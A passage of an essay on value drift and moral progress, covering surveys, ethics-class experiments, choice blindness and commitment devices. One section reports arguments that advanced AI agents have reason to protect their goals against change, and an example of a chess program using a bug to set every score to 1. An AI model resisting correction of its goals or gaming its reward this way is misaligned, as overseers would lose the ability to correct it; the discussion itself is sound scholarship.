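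Reasoning can also spread a value without revealing a moral truth. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may be unable to explain the difference when a friend presses her. If she gives up the meat, her wish to be consistent explains the change. Hopster admits that consistency alone doesn't determine which view she changes, since the owner could also decide that dog fighting is acceptable.

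Abolition is a good test of whether moral insight causes moral change. People questioned the morality of slavery long before the abolitionists succeeded, whereas we would expect abolition to have come sooner if recognising that slavery was wrong had been enough to end it. Hopster cites historical work by Pleasants, who argues that the campaign also needed a workable alternative to slavery, which the growth of wage labour provided. This suggests that moral insight was not enough, though it may still have been necessary, since someone had to think that slavery was worth replacing.

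Hopster adds that those who pressed for moral change were usually groups demanding what they were owed, not experts solving moral puzzles. But a slave who demands freedom, besides having an interest in the matter, knows better than his owner what slavery is like.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

It is hard to tell these explanations apart because wealth, safety, education and liberal values have so often risen together. The most useful cases would be countries where they separate:

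| If the trend comes mainly from | A liberal country becomes poor and unsafe | A poor country becomes well informed but no richer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering moral truths | Its values mostly stay liberal | Its values slowly become liberal |
| Growing wealth | Its values become less liberal | Its values change little |
| Relief from threats, real or imagined | Its values become less liberal | Its values become more liberal if people learn that outsiders are harmless |

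The first row is the least definite, because Huemer could say that fear brings old biases back. Hanson's claim about selection would take longer to test. If he is right, liberal cultures will shrink over several generations even if hardly any of their members change their minds.

If people everywhere are discovering the same moral truths, their values should converge. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, looked for convergence in surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values they examined. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

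Countries' values can diverge even if they are all changing in the same direction, because some may change faster than others. *Cultures and Persons* reports that support for individual freedom rose in almost all the countries sampled, but more slowly in traditional economies. On obedience, however, Pakistan and Australia moved in opposite directions. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries of similar wealth held similar values throughout the period, which fits Hanson's explanation better than Huemer's. But the period was only four decades, which is short for a trend that Huemer measures in centuries.

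Hanson also argues that a steady trend in values is a sign of something other than rational learning. If a rational person expects tomorrow's evidence to make her more opposed to eating meat, she should already be more opposed to it today, so her future changes of mind should be unpredictable. But societies are not ideal reasoners. If most people can accept only a small departure from what they grew up with, as Huemer thinks, even real learning will be slow and predictable. The argument applies better to individuals. Someone who is sure that her grandchildren will condemn factory farming, and that they will be right, has no good reason to put off condemning it herself.

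On present evidence, wealth and security seem to explain more of the trend than the discovery of moral truths does. Particular changes can still be improvements. For example, people may have stopped hunting witches because they became richer and less frightened, but they were still right that their neighbours were not witches.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Even if past changes were improvements, present values may still be badly wrong. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that they probably are. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He addresses his fellow moral realists and assumes people can do great wrong while sincerely believing they are doing right.

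His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society oppressed people because of their sex, race, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners, or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible seem to have thought well of themselves. We are in much the same position as they were, so we probably have serious blind spots too.

The argument relies on our own values to judge that past societies went wrong, but this weakens it less than it seems to. If we are right about those societies, then societies often make grave moral mistakes. If we are wrong about them, we are making a large moral mistake ourselves, though perhaps not a catastrophic one.

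*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) identifies the assumption that the present resembles the past as the weakest point. Williams points out that having a record of moral progress does not set us apart from our predecessors, because the Romans had one too. They congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they continued to crucify people and keep slaves.

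A record of moral corrections may even be a sign that more errors remain. An editor who finds more mistakes each time she reads a manuscript should expect to find some on the next reading. A number falling towards zero would be reassuring, but Huemer says that moral change has been speeding up. Williams similarly thinks that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, which suggests that his generation is not the first.

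Modern democracies have free newspapers, scientific research and votes for nearly all adults, so they may notice their mistakes sooner than Rome did. This is a real difference, but it helps most with wrongs done to people who can complain, which excludes animals and people who are not yet born.

### Fifteen chances to be wrong

Williams's second argument does not rely on history. A society can be wrong about many things, including who matters morally, how much its members owe to the poor abroad, how harshly to punish criminals, and what to leave to future generations. Avoiding one error can mean making another. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, Americans have allowed about a million grave wrongs a year. If fetuses have no moral importance, a similar number of women each year may be upending their lives because their culture wrongly taught them that they ought to continue an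 accidental pregnancy. The worst mistake may instead concern animals. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering 100 million American pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people.

Suppose that, for each of fifteen practices, we are 95 per cent confident that it is not catastrophically wrong. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that none of the fifteen is catastrophically wrong is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

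The errors are probably not independent. Williams says that his figure is too generous to us because many of them exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But the effect can be very small. If fourteen of the errors form seven pairs of opposites, each pair has a 90 per cent chance of containing no error, and the chance of no error at all is 0.9⁷ × 0.95, or about 45 per cent.

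Errors with a common source matter more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that our society cares far too little about outsiders. If it does, each practice has a 41 per cent chance of being gravely wrong, and if it doesn't, each has a 1 per cent chance. The overall chance for each practice is still 5 per cent, because (0.1 × 0.41) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05. But the chance that all fifteen are sound is now about 77 per cent, because (0.1 × 0.59¹⁵) + (0.9 × 0.99¹⁵) ≈ 0.77.

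| How the possible errors are related | Chance that all 15 practices are sound |
|---|---|
| No two practices can both be wrong | 25% |
| Seven pairs of opposite errors and one other | 45% |
| Independent | 46% |
| Common source, as in the example | 77% |
| All wrong together or all sound together | 95% |

When errors have a common source, it is less likely that any practice is wrong, but the errors come in groups. The average number of wrong practices is 0.75 in every row. In the example, if our society does care too little about outsiders, about six of the fifteen practices will be wrong at once.

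The result also depends on the 5 per cent, which Williams chose as an illustration. The chance that all fifteen practices are sound, if they are independent, rises to 86 per cent with 99 per cent confidence in each and falls to 21 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. Few people are entitled to be 99 per cent sure about abortion or what they owe to the global poor. The full list of possible errors is probably also longer than fifteen, and includes some that hardly anyone has considered. Williams mentions the possibility that one half of each person's brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness that nobody has ever tried to help. His exact figure therefore means little, but the risk is small only if people can be very confident about each practice or if the errors have a strong common source.

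Part of Williams's conclusion still applies to people who reject moral realism, although he thinks they can escape it. An anti-realist can use the same calculation to estimate how likely it is that we would condemn at least one of our practices if we knew all the facts and thought for long enough. Rejecting realism does more damage to the historical argument, because it is unclear how many Romans would have turned against slavery after full reflection, given the values they started with.

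### The impression of moral decline

Many people have the opposite worry from Williams and think their society used to be better. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether people's morality had changed, which a total of 220,772 Americans answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said it had got worse. They were about as likely to say so in the early surveys as in the recent ones. Results from 59 other countries were similar.

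If morality had been declining all that time, people's descriptions of those around them should have got steadily worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert examined 107 survey questions, put to nearly 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020, about how people were behaving at the time. The questions included whether someone had treated the respondent with respect the day before, and whether the respondent had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers.

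In another study, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times:

| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| 20 years after birth | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

People of different ages thus dated the start of moral decline to roughly when they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* repeated this study and confirmed all four findings it tested.

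Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers in the present, while their bad memories of the past fade faster than good ones. This would also explain why participants thought the people they knew personally had improved. The researchers say their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The surveys measure everyday decency, not whether people's values are correct, and rely largely on what people report. A society could remain equally polite for seventy years while becoming much more or less just. When asked about particular groups, 59 per cent of respondents said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same about gay people and people with physical disabilities.

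The same person can therefore believe that society has become fairer and that people have become worse. She would probably have the first impression however she had come to hold her values, and the second even if nobody's behaviour had changed. To judge whether her community's values are getting better or worse, she would do better to look at how it treats particular people and whether the beliefs it uses to justify that treatment are true.

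## Which ways of changing one's values tend to improve them?

Alice can often find out how she came to hold her moral conclusions, even though nobody can count how many of them are true. If some ways of changing one's mind tend to produce better values than others, knowing how she changed hers would help her judge whether her values have improved.

When Jurczyk asked in 2019 whether value drift is good or bad, a forum member, Larks, replied with four cases. In the first, a person thinks hard about an issue, decides that two of their values conflict and prioritises one. In the second, a blow to the head changes someone's personality and values. In the third, years of propaganda wear a person down until they love "Dear Leader". In the fourth, a person unconsciously senses that an opinion is high-status and finds it convenient to adopt it.

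Larks thought that our current values would endorse the first of these changes but not the others. Larks's impression, given without figures, was that the first kind is rare and that most changes that seem to come from careful thought really come from propaganda or status. If this is right, remembering that you thought about an issue is poor evidence that thinking changed your mind, because people who pick up a fashionable opinion can usually give reasons for it too.

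A bad process can also have a good result. A cruel man might become gentle after a head injury, and his family would be right to be glad. But head injuries are not a reliable way to make cruel men gentle, because most would not have this effect. Knowing the process behind a change in values can therefore show only whether such changes tend to be improvements.

### Legitimate changes

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts about AI, Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, whatever the new values are. Ammann doesn't want AI systems to change people's values illegitimately or to prevent legitimate changes. The main examples, however, are about people and jazz.

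Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love the music. Both acquire the same harmless taste, so anything wrong with Elsa's change must lie in how it came about. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures. A government can be legitimate because it won a fair election, even if its policies are bad.

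Ammann suggests looking at how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up jazz at any time. Elsa may have joined the cult freely, but its methods then weakened her ability to leave. A third person, Finley, falls in between. A recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to love jazz, and the platform was designed largely to make money.

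These criteria favour people who value directing their own lives, and not everyone does. A novice who asks her abbot to break her will, for example, hopes to lose the control that Ammann wants her to keep. Parents shape their children's values long before the children can direct the process, and most people think good parents should. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and names parenting and education as cases for further work.

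One reader objected that it can be sensible to begin a change that one can't stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann saw the appeal of this and accepted that the criteria would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, but thought that abandoning them would risk much worse outcomes. That may be right, but it is itself a judgment about which outcomes are worse.

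Some bad changes also meet the criteria. The timid man who taught himself to enjoy frightening people, for example, directed the whole process and could have stopped whenever he liked.

Another reason to distrust Elsa's change is that the cult could have used the same drugs and pressure to make her hate jazz, so her love of it is no evidence that jazz is worth loving. Daniel's method was more discriminating, because if he had spent those weeks listening to a car alarm, he would probably not have come to love it. A monk and a liberal can both ask whether a process would have led people to one value as easily as to its opposite, because the question doesn't require them to prize independence.

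### Argument

Argument passes this test if good arguments persuade people more than bad ones do. But for a long time there was little evidence that moral arguments changed people's everyday behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The first group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it in small groups for 50 minutes, and could also watch a short film online.

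The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. After the class on meat, the share of students' purchases that contained meat fell from 28 to 25 per cent. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, it fell from 52 to 45 per cent. The students who had studied charity bought as much meat as before.

All the tutors who taught the class on meat were vegetarians, and the film included footage from factory farms, so something other than the argument might have influenced the students. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers repeated the study with 730 students. Most of the tutors were not vegetarians this time, and only about half the discussion groups saw the film. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable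 difference. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and compared them with those of 226 students who had not taken the classes:

| | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| No class on meat | 31% | 30% |
| Reading and discussion | 30% | 25% |
| Reading, discussion and film | 30% | 21% |

The film may have made students change their purchases more, but the sample was too small to be sure. The fall in meat purchases among students who only read and talked was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant for larger purchases. Students whose tutors ate meat cut down about as much as those with vegetarian tutors.

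The effect may also wear off. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which economics students learned about meat's effects on health and the climate. The share of their purchases that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

These studies show that an ethics class can change students' opinions and, for a while, what they eat. Whether the students improved depends on whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, which researchers can't learn from receipts. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think North Americans should eat less of this meat, so they expected any effect to be in that direction. The tutors raised points on both sides, but the students read no article defending meat-eating. Nobody tested whether an equally skilful essay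 in its defence would have made students buy more meat.

Studies disagree about whether time to reflect makes people more responsive to good arguments. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument that incest between consenting adult siblings was morally acceptable, then asked them to judge a case of it. The strength of the argument mattered more when people had time to reflect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), a later paper with the same title, reports two larger experiments with Czech students that did not find this pattern. Among 347 students, neither a stronger argument nor two minutes to think about it made a difference. Among 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, and time to think did not increase it.

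People sometimes resolve conflicts between their values by thinking, as in Larks's first case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people sometimes gave up a moral judgment when they realised it clashed with a principle they accepted. This makes a person more consistent but not always more correct.

People also often keep their original view after considering reasons to change it. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas and then to consider reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. People usually kept their original choice. This suggests that when someone's values change a great deal, arguments are seldom the whole explanation. Keeping a decision is not always a failure of reasoning, though, since the person may have already thought of the opposing reasons.

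### A career in ethics

If moral reasoning makes people better, it should have helped professional ethicists most. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews 18 comparisons between ethicists and other academics, nearly all from the pair's own research. Ethicists replied to 62 per cent of emails that appeared to come from students, and other philosophers to 59 per cent. At conferences, 12 per cent of the audience left rubbish behind, both in ethics sessions and in other sessions. Of the obscure philosophy books that were off library shelves, 8.5 per cent of those on ethics were missing, compared with 5.7 per cent of the rest.

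Fifteen of the 18 comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of them, they counted bad behaviour in 20.8 per cent of observations of ethicists and 21.1 per cent of observations of other philosophers.

Ethicists' opinions differed more from those of other academics. In the survey that they describe in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust questioned 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects. The answers about eating mammals were:

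| | Thought that eating it regularly is bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors of other subjects to think that eating meat is bad, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it recently. However, 27 per cent of ethicists said they never ate mammals, compared with 14 per cent of the other professors.

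The results on charity were also mixed. About two thirds of ethicists said they had given away at least 3 per cent of their income, compared with 42 per cent of other philosophers. But Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half the people they contacted that they would donate $10 to charity for each completed survey. This raised the other philosophers' response rate from 59 to 67 per cent, while the ethicists' rate stayed at 59 per cent. Only the other philosophers, who had reported giving less than the ethicists, clearly responded to the chance to help a charity.

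These findings don't show how studying ethics changes a person, because nobody measured the ethicists' behavior before they studied it. People who worry about their own conduct might be more likely to choose ethics, so ethicists could have started below average and improved to average. The researchers also measured what was convenient and, as they point out, did not observe whether ethicists speak more gently to their children.

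The findings also concern conduct more than values. Ethicists may have discovered that eating meat is wrong but find it hard to stop, in which case their values are better than one would infer from what they eat. Or they may have adopted a strict opinion that is easy to hold because they don't act on it.

A survey in China casts doubt on the idea that ethicists have discovered the truth about meat. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) surveyed 368 professors, 151 of them ethicists. Only one ethicist thought that regularly eating mammals was bad, and 85 per cent thought it morally neutral. If professional reflection reliably led to the truth about meat, Chinese and American ethicists should be closer to agreement. Their verdicts seem to depend heavily on which questions their colleagues and culture treat as moral ones. Only 8 per cent of the professors contacted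 in China replied, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Hou and colleagues found that Chinese ethicists behaved much like other professors on most issues. But the ethicists reported eating meat at 5.2 meals a week, compared with 6.6 for professors outside philosophy, and an earlier survey in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists ate less meat. Reflection may change conduct most when it concerns a specific act that is easy to avoid. These findings rely on self-reports, though, and Schwitzgebel and Rust found at least one suspicious answer in 56 per cent of the ethicists' questionnaires.

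### Defending an answer one never gave

People can sincerely give reasons for a view and still be wrong about how they came to hold it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed this with a trick clipboard. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. When people turned the first page over, a slip of paper with some of the statements on it stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing versions with the opposite meaning underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

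The researchers then asked people to read out three of their answers and explain them. The researchers had reversed two of the three, and 69 per cent of people accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. People who didn't notice a change often defended their new position well. Three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

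Psychologists call this choice blindness. People with a strong opinion on an issue were somewhat more likely to notice a reversal, but even those who had chosen 1 or 9 missed 31 per cent of them. Those who said that their moral opinions were strong in general noticed no more than anyone else. Politically active people noticed more reversals when the statements were about current controversies.

Some participants may have noticed that something was wrong and gone along with it out of politeness. To make this less likely, the researchers set no time limit and said they would not judge anyone's opinions. Afterwards, they asked several times whether anything had seemed odd, hinting more strongly each time. Politeness also wouldn't easily explain why the effect can last. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, people's political views were still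 different a week later, especially if they had been free to justify the false answers at length. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two more experiments with lasting effects.

This supports Larks's warning. A person whose opinion changed because of a strip of glue could later remember, accurately, that she had thought about the issue and found good reasons for her view. But she would have found reasons for the other side just as readily if the slip had stayed in place.

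The trick had no tendency to improve anyone's values, because it reversed people's answers whether they were right or wrong. A process like this makes a group's views more accurate only if most of its members were mistaken at first.

Hall and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that people may be flexible because the issues are hard. Someone who can see the case for both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict may be wiser than someone who can see only one. But these participants thought the opposing view they were explaining was their own, so they had no reason to compare it with the one they had actually held.

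### Other people

Few of the eighteen effective altruists Jurczyk interviewed named arguments as the main thing that would change their values. Fifteen said they would stop being effective altruists if they lost touch with the community, for example by moving to a place without an active group, losing a job at one of its organisations or falling out with other members. Twelve said that they or others might leave because of competing values, such as family, comfort, or another political or religious cause.

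Three interviewees thought they had already drifted somewhat from effective altruist values. One blamed conflict with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed both burnout and leaving a city with an active community.

These are people's theories about themselves and their friends, and choice blindness is a reason to be wary of them. The sample was also unusually committed. Jurczyk asked participants to refer people who had left the movement, but only two of those referred agreed to an interview, and both were still heavily involved. People who had left might have named other causes, including arguments against the movement.

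The students who studied meat provide more direct evidence of social influence. At the end of each discussion, the tutor asked students to pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, then left the room. Students pledged by drawing an anonymous doodle on a shared sheet. The share who pledged ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across groups, although all had read the same article. One tutor reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Students were also more likely to pledge if their tutor had mentioned being vegetarian.

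Social influence doesn't always make people more like those around them. One respondent to Jurczyk's 2019 question described spending time among people who had no interest in nature or science and were sometimes intolerant. The respondent had to compromise on many values and concluded that it was better to avoid such people and be less tolerant.

A community can help people keep their values, whether good or bad. One interviewee said effective altruism had become a core part of their identity, that being around other members reinforced it, and that they would feel "purposeless" without it. A member of almost any close-knit movement could say the same. Jurczyk therefore advises people who want to stay altruistic to spend time with others who are trying to do good, but not only with effective altruists.

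Moving away from a community's values can also be an improvement. One interviewee thought their own drift was good, because they still valued effective altruism about as much as before but now valued their health and sanity far more. They had found it hard to get anything done without looking after themselves. This person had drifted by the narrow definition, but they may end up doing more good.

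### What to look for in a process

Different standards for judging a change in values often lead to different conclusions about its results, but they differ less on how the change should happen. By all of them, it is better for a change to come from true information. Most people's present values include a wish not to be fooled, and realists want beliefs that lead them towards moral truth. Idealised values are by definition well informed, and in Pettigrew's account the present self decides using the best evidence it has.

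False information can improve someone's values by luck. Suppose a tyrant frees his prisoners because he believes in a curse that a fortune-teller made up. He has acted better, but he may lock them up again when he learns the truth. True information can also mislead. For example, an advocate can show real footage but leave out whatever would weaken the case.

That is one reason to favour changes that other people have had a chance to challenge. The people in the Swedish park could defend almost anything to themselves, so it means little that a person finds her own reasons convincing. It means more if those reasons survive objections from someone who disagrees. Feeling surer after a discussion doesn't show that they have, because discussion can raise confidence either way. It also matters who takes part, since the sons of slaveholders could debate slavery for years and answer every objection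 they thought of without ever hearing what a slave would say.

Someone who judges by her present values has less reason than a moral realist to welcome objections, since they might change those values. But she would still want to know if she had misunderstood the facts or if two of her values conflicted.

Reversible changes are safer because a person who finds she made a mistake can go back. They also give her later selves a say, which matters on Pettigrew's view. The students who gave up meat could order a burger the next day. Someone whose job and friends all depend on a movement has a harder time changing her mind about it, even if nobody would stop her from leaving. And if she can't go back, her contentment may be an adaptive preference. Still, some good changes are irreversible, such as becoming a parent, which makes many people better.

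It is also a good sign when nobody gains from the change. Someone who gains only if you adopt a certain value has a motive to persuade you even if it wouldn't make you better. Dear Leader needs his citizens' love, and the company that shows Finley videos makes more money the longer Finley watches. A tutor, by contrast, earns the same whether or not her students give up meat. When someone does gain, that is a reason to examine the arguments more carefully, but it doesn't prove that the change is bad, since slaves gained more than anyone from abolition.

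Sometimes people profit from a change in their own values, as Alice does. As far as anyone knows, nobody lied to her about charity, and she could start giving more tomorrow. But her new view saves her money, and there is no sign that she ever discussed her reasons with someone likely to object.

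## When does value drift help, and when should it be resisted?

Suppose Alice had realised at nineteen that she might care less about strangers by thirty. She could have tried to prevent the change, or arranged for her money to go to charity whatever she wanted later. To decide whether either was wise, she would have had to judge whether her older self was likely to be wrong, using the values that her older self might have corrected.

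### Protecting a goal

People are more likely to achieve something if they keep wanting it. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that this gives almost every advanced AI system a reason to protect its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about the paper, he imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who gives it the goal of burning them. If the agent foresaw that it would destroy the books it wanted to keep, its love of books would give it a reason to stop the arsonist.

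In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restricts the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent should readily change its other aims when it learns something new. For example, if Alice wants to save lives, she should stop funding a charity if she learns that it doesn't save any.

An agent's present goals can give it reason to change even its final goals. Bostrom notes that an agent might come to value keeping its word for its own sake, so that others will trust it, or might already want to become more compassionate. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to keep the rest.

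Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when the argument holds for agents that can rewrite their own goals and that choose whatever action has the highest expected score. It is safe to let such an agent rewrite its goals only if it foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour and scores the resulting future by its current goal.

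Their example of what can go wrong is a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns a score between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets the program replace its goal with one that gives every situation a score of 1. If the program scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, it should use the bug, because playing chess well could not earn a higher score, but if it scores the future by its original goal, it should ignore the bug and try to win.

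People often meet neither condition. They probably underestimate how much their values will change, and many judge a choice by how content they expect to be afterwards. A woman who judges this way and expects to stop wanting an education might see no reason to fight for one. So the argument describes what an ideal agent would do, but doesn't predict that people will keep their values.

Language models don't reliably keep to the values they are given either. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told three smaller models to put one value ahead of another, and planted comments in the code supporting the other. When told to put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction every time by the ninth of twelve tasks. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had models play 1,200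 people with assigned values. Between 2 and 7 per cent of the characters drifted over repeated conversations, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. These results don't refute an argument about ideal agents.

Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Perhaps Alice ultimately wants to do whatever is right, and giving a tenth is only her best guess at what that is. Revising the guess would then serve her goal, just as dropping a useless charity would.

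But such a general goal gives her little protection against drift. At thirty, Alice can say she still wants to do what is right and now thinks one per cent is enough. Most people also care about particular things. A father who loves his daughter would not agree to become indifferent to her, even if he knew he would still want to do the right thing.

### Small steps

Someone who would refuse a large change in her values may accept it in small steps. Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* with a fictional Gandhi, who refuses to take a pill that would make him a murderer, even for a million dollars. He then accepts the same sum to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could save lives by donating the money.

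Gandhi might decide that he can safely take five of these pills. After the fifth, however, he cares slightly less about non-violence than he did at the start, and thinks five more would be fine. If he keeps reasoning like this, he ends up as a murderer with about $100 million.

Alexander proposes that the original Gandhi commit himself to stopping at five pills. He could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He has to do this early, because after five pills he would rather set the limit at ten. If he saw where the pills led, he could also refuse the first one, but he would give up $5 million that he could have given away at little risk.

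The Gandhi example is persuasive partly because everyone agrees that he should not become a murderer. Alexander suggests that the Catholic Church may keep some traditional practices because giving up one would make people more willing to give up others. Someone who thinks those practices are mistaken will hope that people do give them up. Similarly, Locke's kind of religious toleration made it easier for later generations to tolerate atheists. An opponent of atheism in Locke's time had as good a reason as Gandhi to set a limit, but most people today are glad that nobody managed to enforce one.

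### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who tries to bind his later self. He is a socialist who expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

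The recipient of a promise can usually release the person who made it, unless the recipient's judgment is clouded, as when a smoker who asked a friend not to give him cigarettes begs for one. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, but Parfit suggests that his wife might still feel bound, because the young man to whom she made the promise is in a sense no longer there to release her.

This depends on Parfit's view that a person's survival is a matter of degree, like a nation's. Historians can treat medieval and modern England as one nation or as two. Once they know how the people and institutions changed, there is no further fact about whether it is the same nation. Memories, intentions and character likewise connect the stages of a person's life more or less strongly. When the connections are weak, Parfit thinks it can be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self.

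In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that this view also undermines the young man's plan. If the older man is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by her younger self's promise. And although her husband has lost his socialism, he still has some of his memories, projects and traits, so he should keep at least some of his power to release her.

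The story is also more appealing because many readers sympathise with the young man's cause. When Parfit retold it in 1984, the young man described his older self as "corrupted", a word that does not appear in the 1973 version. Suppose instead that a young landowner thought peasants should never own land, and made his wife promise to keep the estates together even if he became a socialist. Parfit's reasoning about promises would apply equally, but far fewer readers would want her to refuse if he later asked her to break them up.

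Williams gives a case in which someone clearly should act against his future self. A man knows he is slipping into mental illness and will eventually murder someone unless he gets psychiatric help. He ought to get it, and if he goes shopping instead, he can't excuse himself by saying that shopping isn't murder. This case is much clearer than the Russian's because hardly anyone thinks the man he would become might be right.

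### Pledges, funds and careers

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it harder to abandon a plan later. Joey Savoie recommends several to people who want to stay altruistic.

A giving pledge is among the weakest commitments, because someone who breaks it usually faces only embarrassment, so it relies on their later conscience. That may be enough for someone who stops caring about strangers but still cares about keeping promises, though it was not enough for Alice. Taking a pledge was one way to qualify for Savoie's sample, and more than half of that sample drifted, but he didn't compare those who had pledged with those who had not. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who pledge are probably more committed to begin with.

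A donor-advised fund binds people more tightly. Once donors pay money in, it can go only to charity, but they can decide later which charities receive it. If Alice thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will lose interest in giving, she can expect $1,000 in a savings account to produce an average of $600 for charity, and the same amount in the fund to produce nearly $1,000.

Whether the extra $400 is worth the loss of freedom depends on why she might change her mind. Suppose a hundred people like Alice each save $1,000, and forty later decide not to donate it. Thirty have simply got used to comfort. The other ten have found a use for the money that their younger selves would also have preferred, such as care for a parent who has nobody else to pay for it. By their younger selves' standards, putting the money in funds would prevent thirty mistakes and cause ten. These numbers are invented,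 but anyone who uses a fund has to make a similar guess.

A fund allows some changes of mind. Alice could switch from malaria to animal welfare, but she couldn't give the money to a poor cousin. And if she lost all interest in giving, she might leave the money in the fund for years.

Savoie also suggests monthly donations, or asking an employer to donate part of one's salary before paying the rest. These arrangements are easy to cancel, so they work better against forgetfulness and temptation than against a real change of values. But one of Savoie's readers thought people usually change what they do first, and their values follow. If so, a monthly donation could help Alice keep her concern for strangers, though monthly dues to a racist party might also help a man keep his racism.

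Savoie warns against career plans such as spending eight years building skills and prestige before moving into altruistic work. If people drifted at the rate his acquaintances did, only about 28 per cent would still be as committed after eight years. At the lower rate among the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2011 team, about 70 per cent would be. Both figures assume a constant rate of drift, but one of his readers expected people who had already stayed a long time to be less likely to leave.

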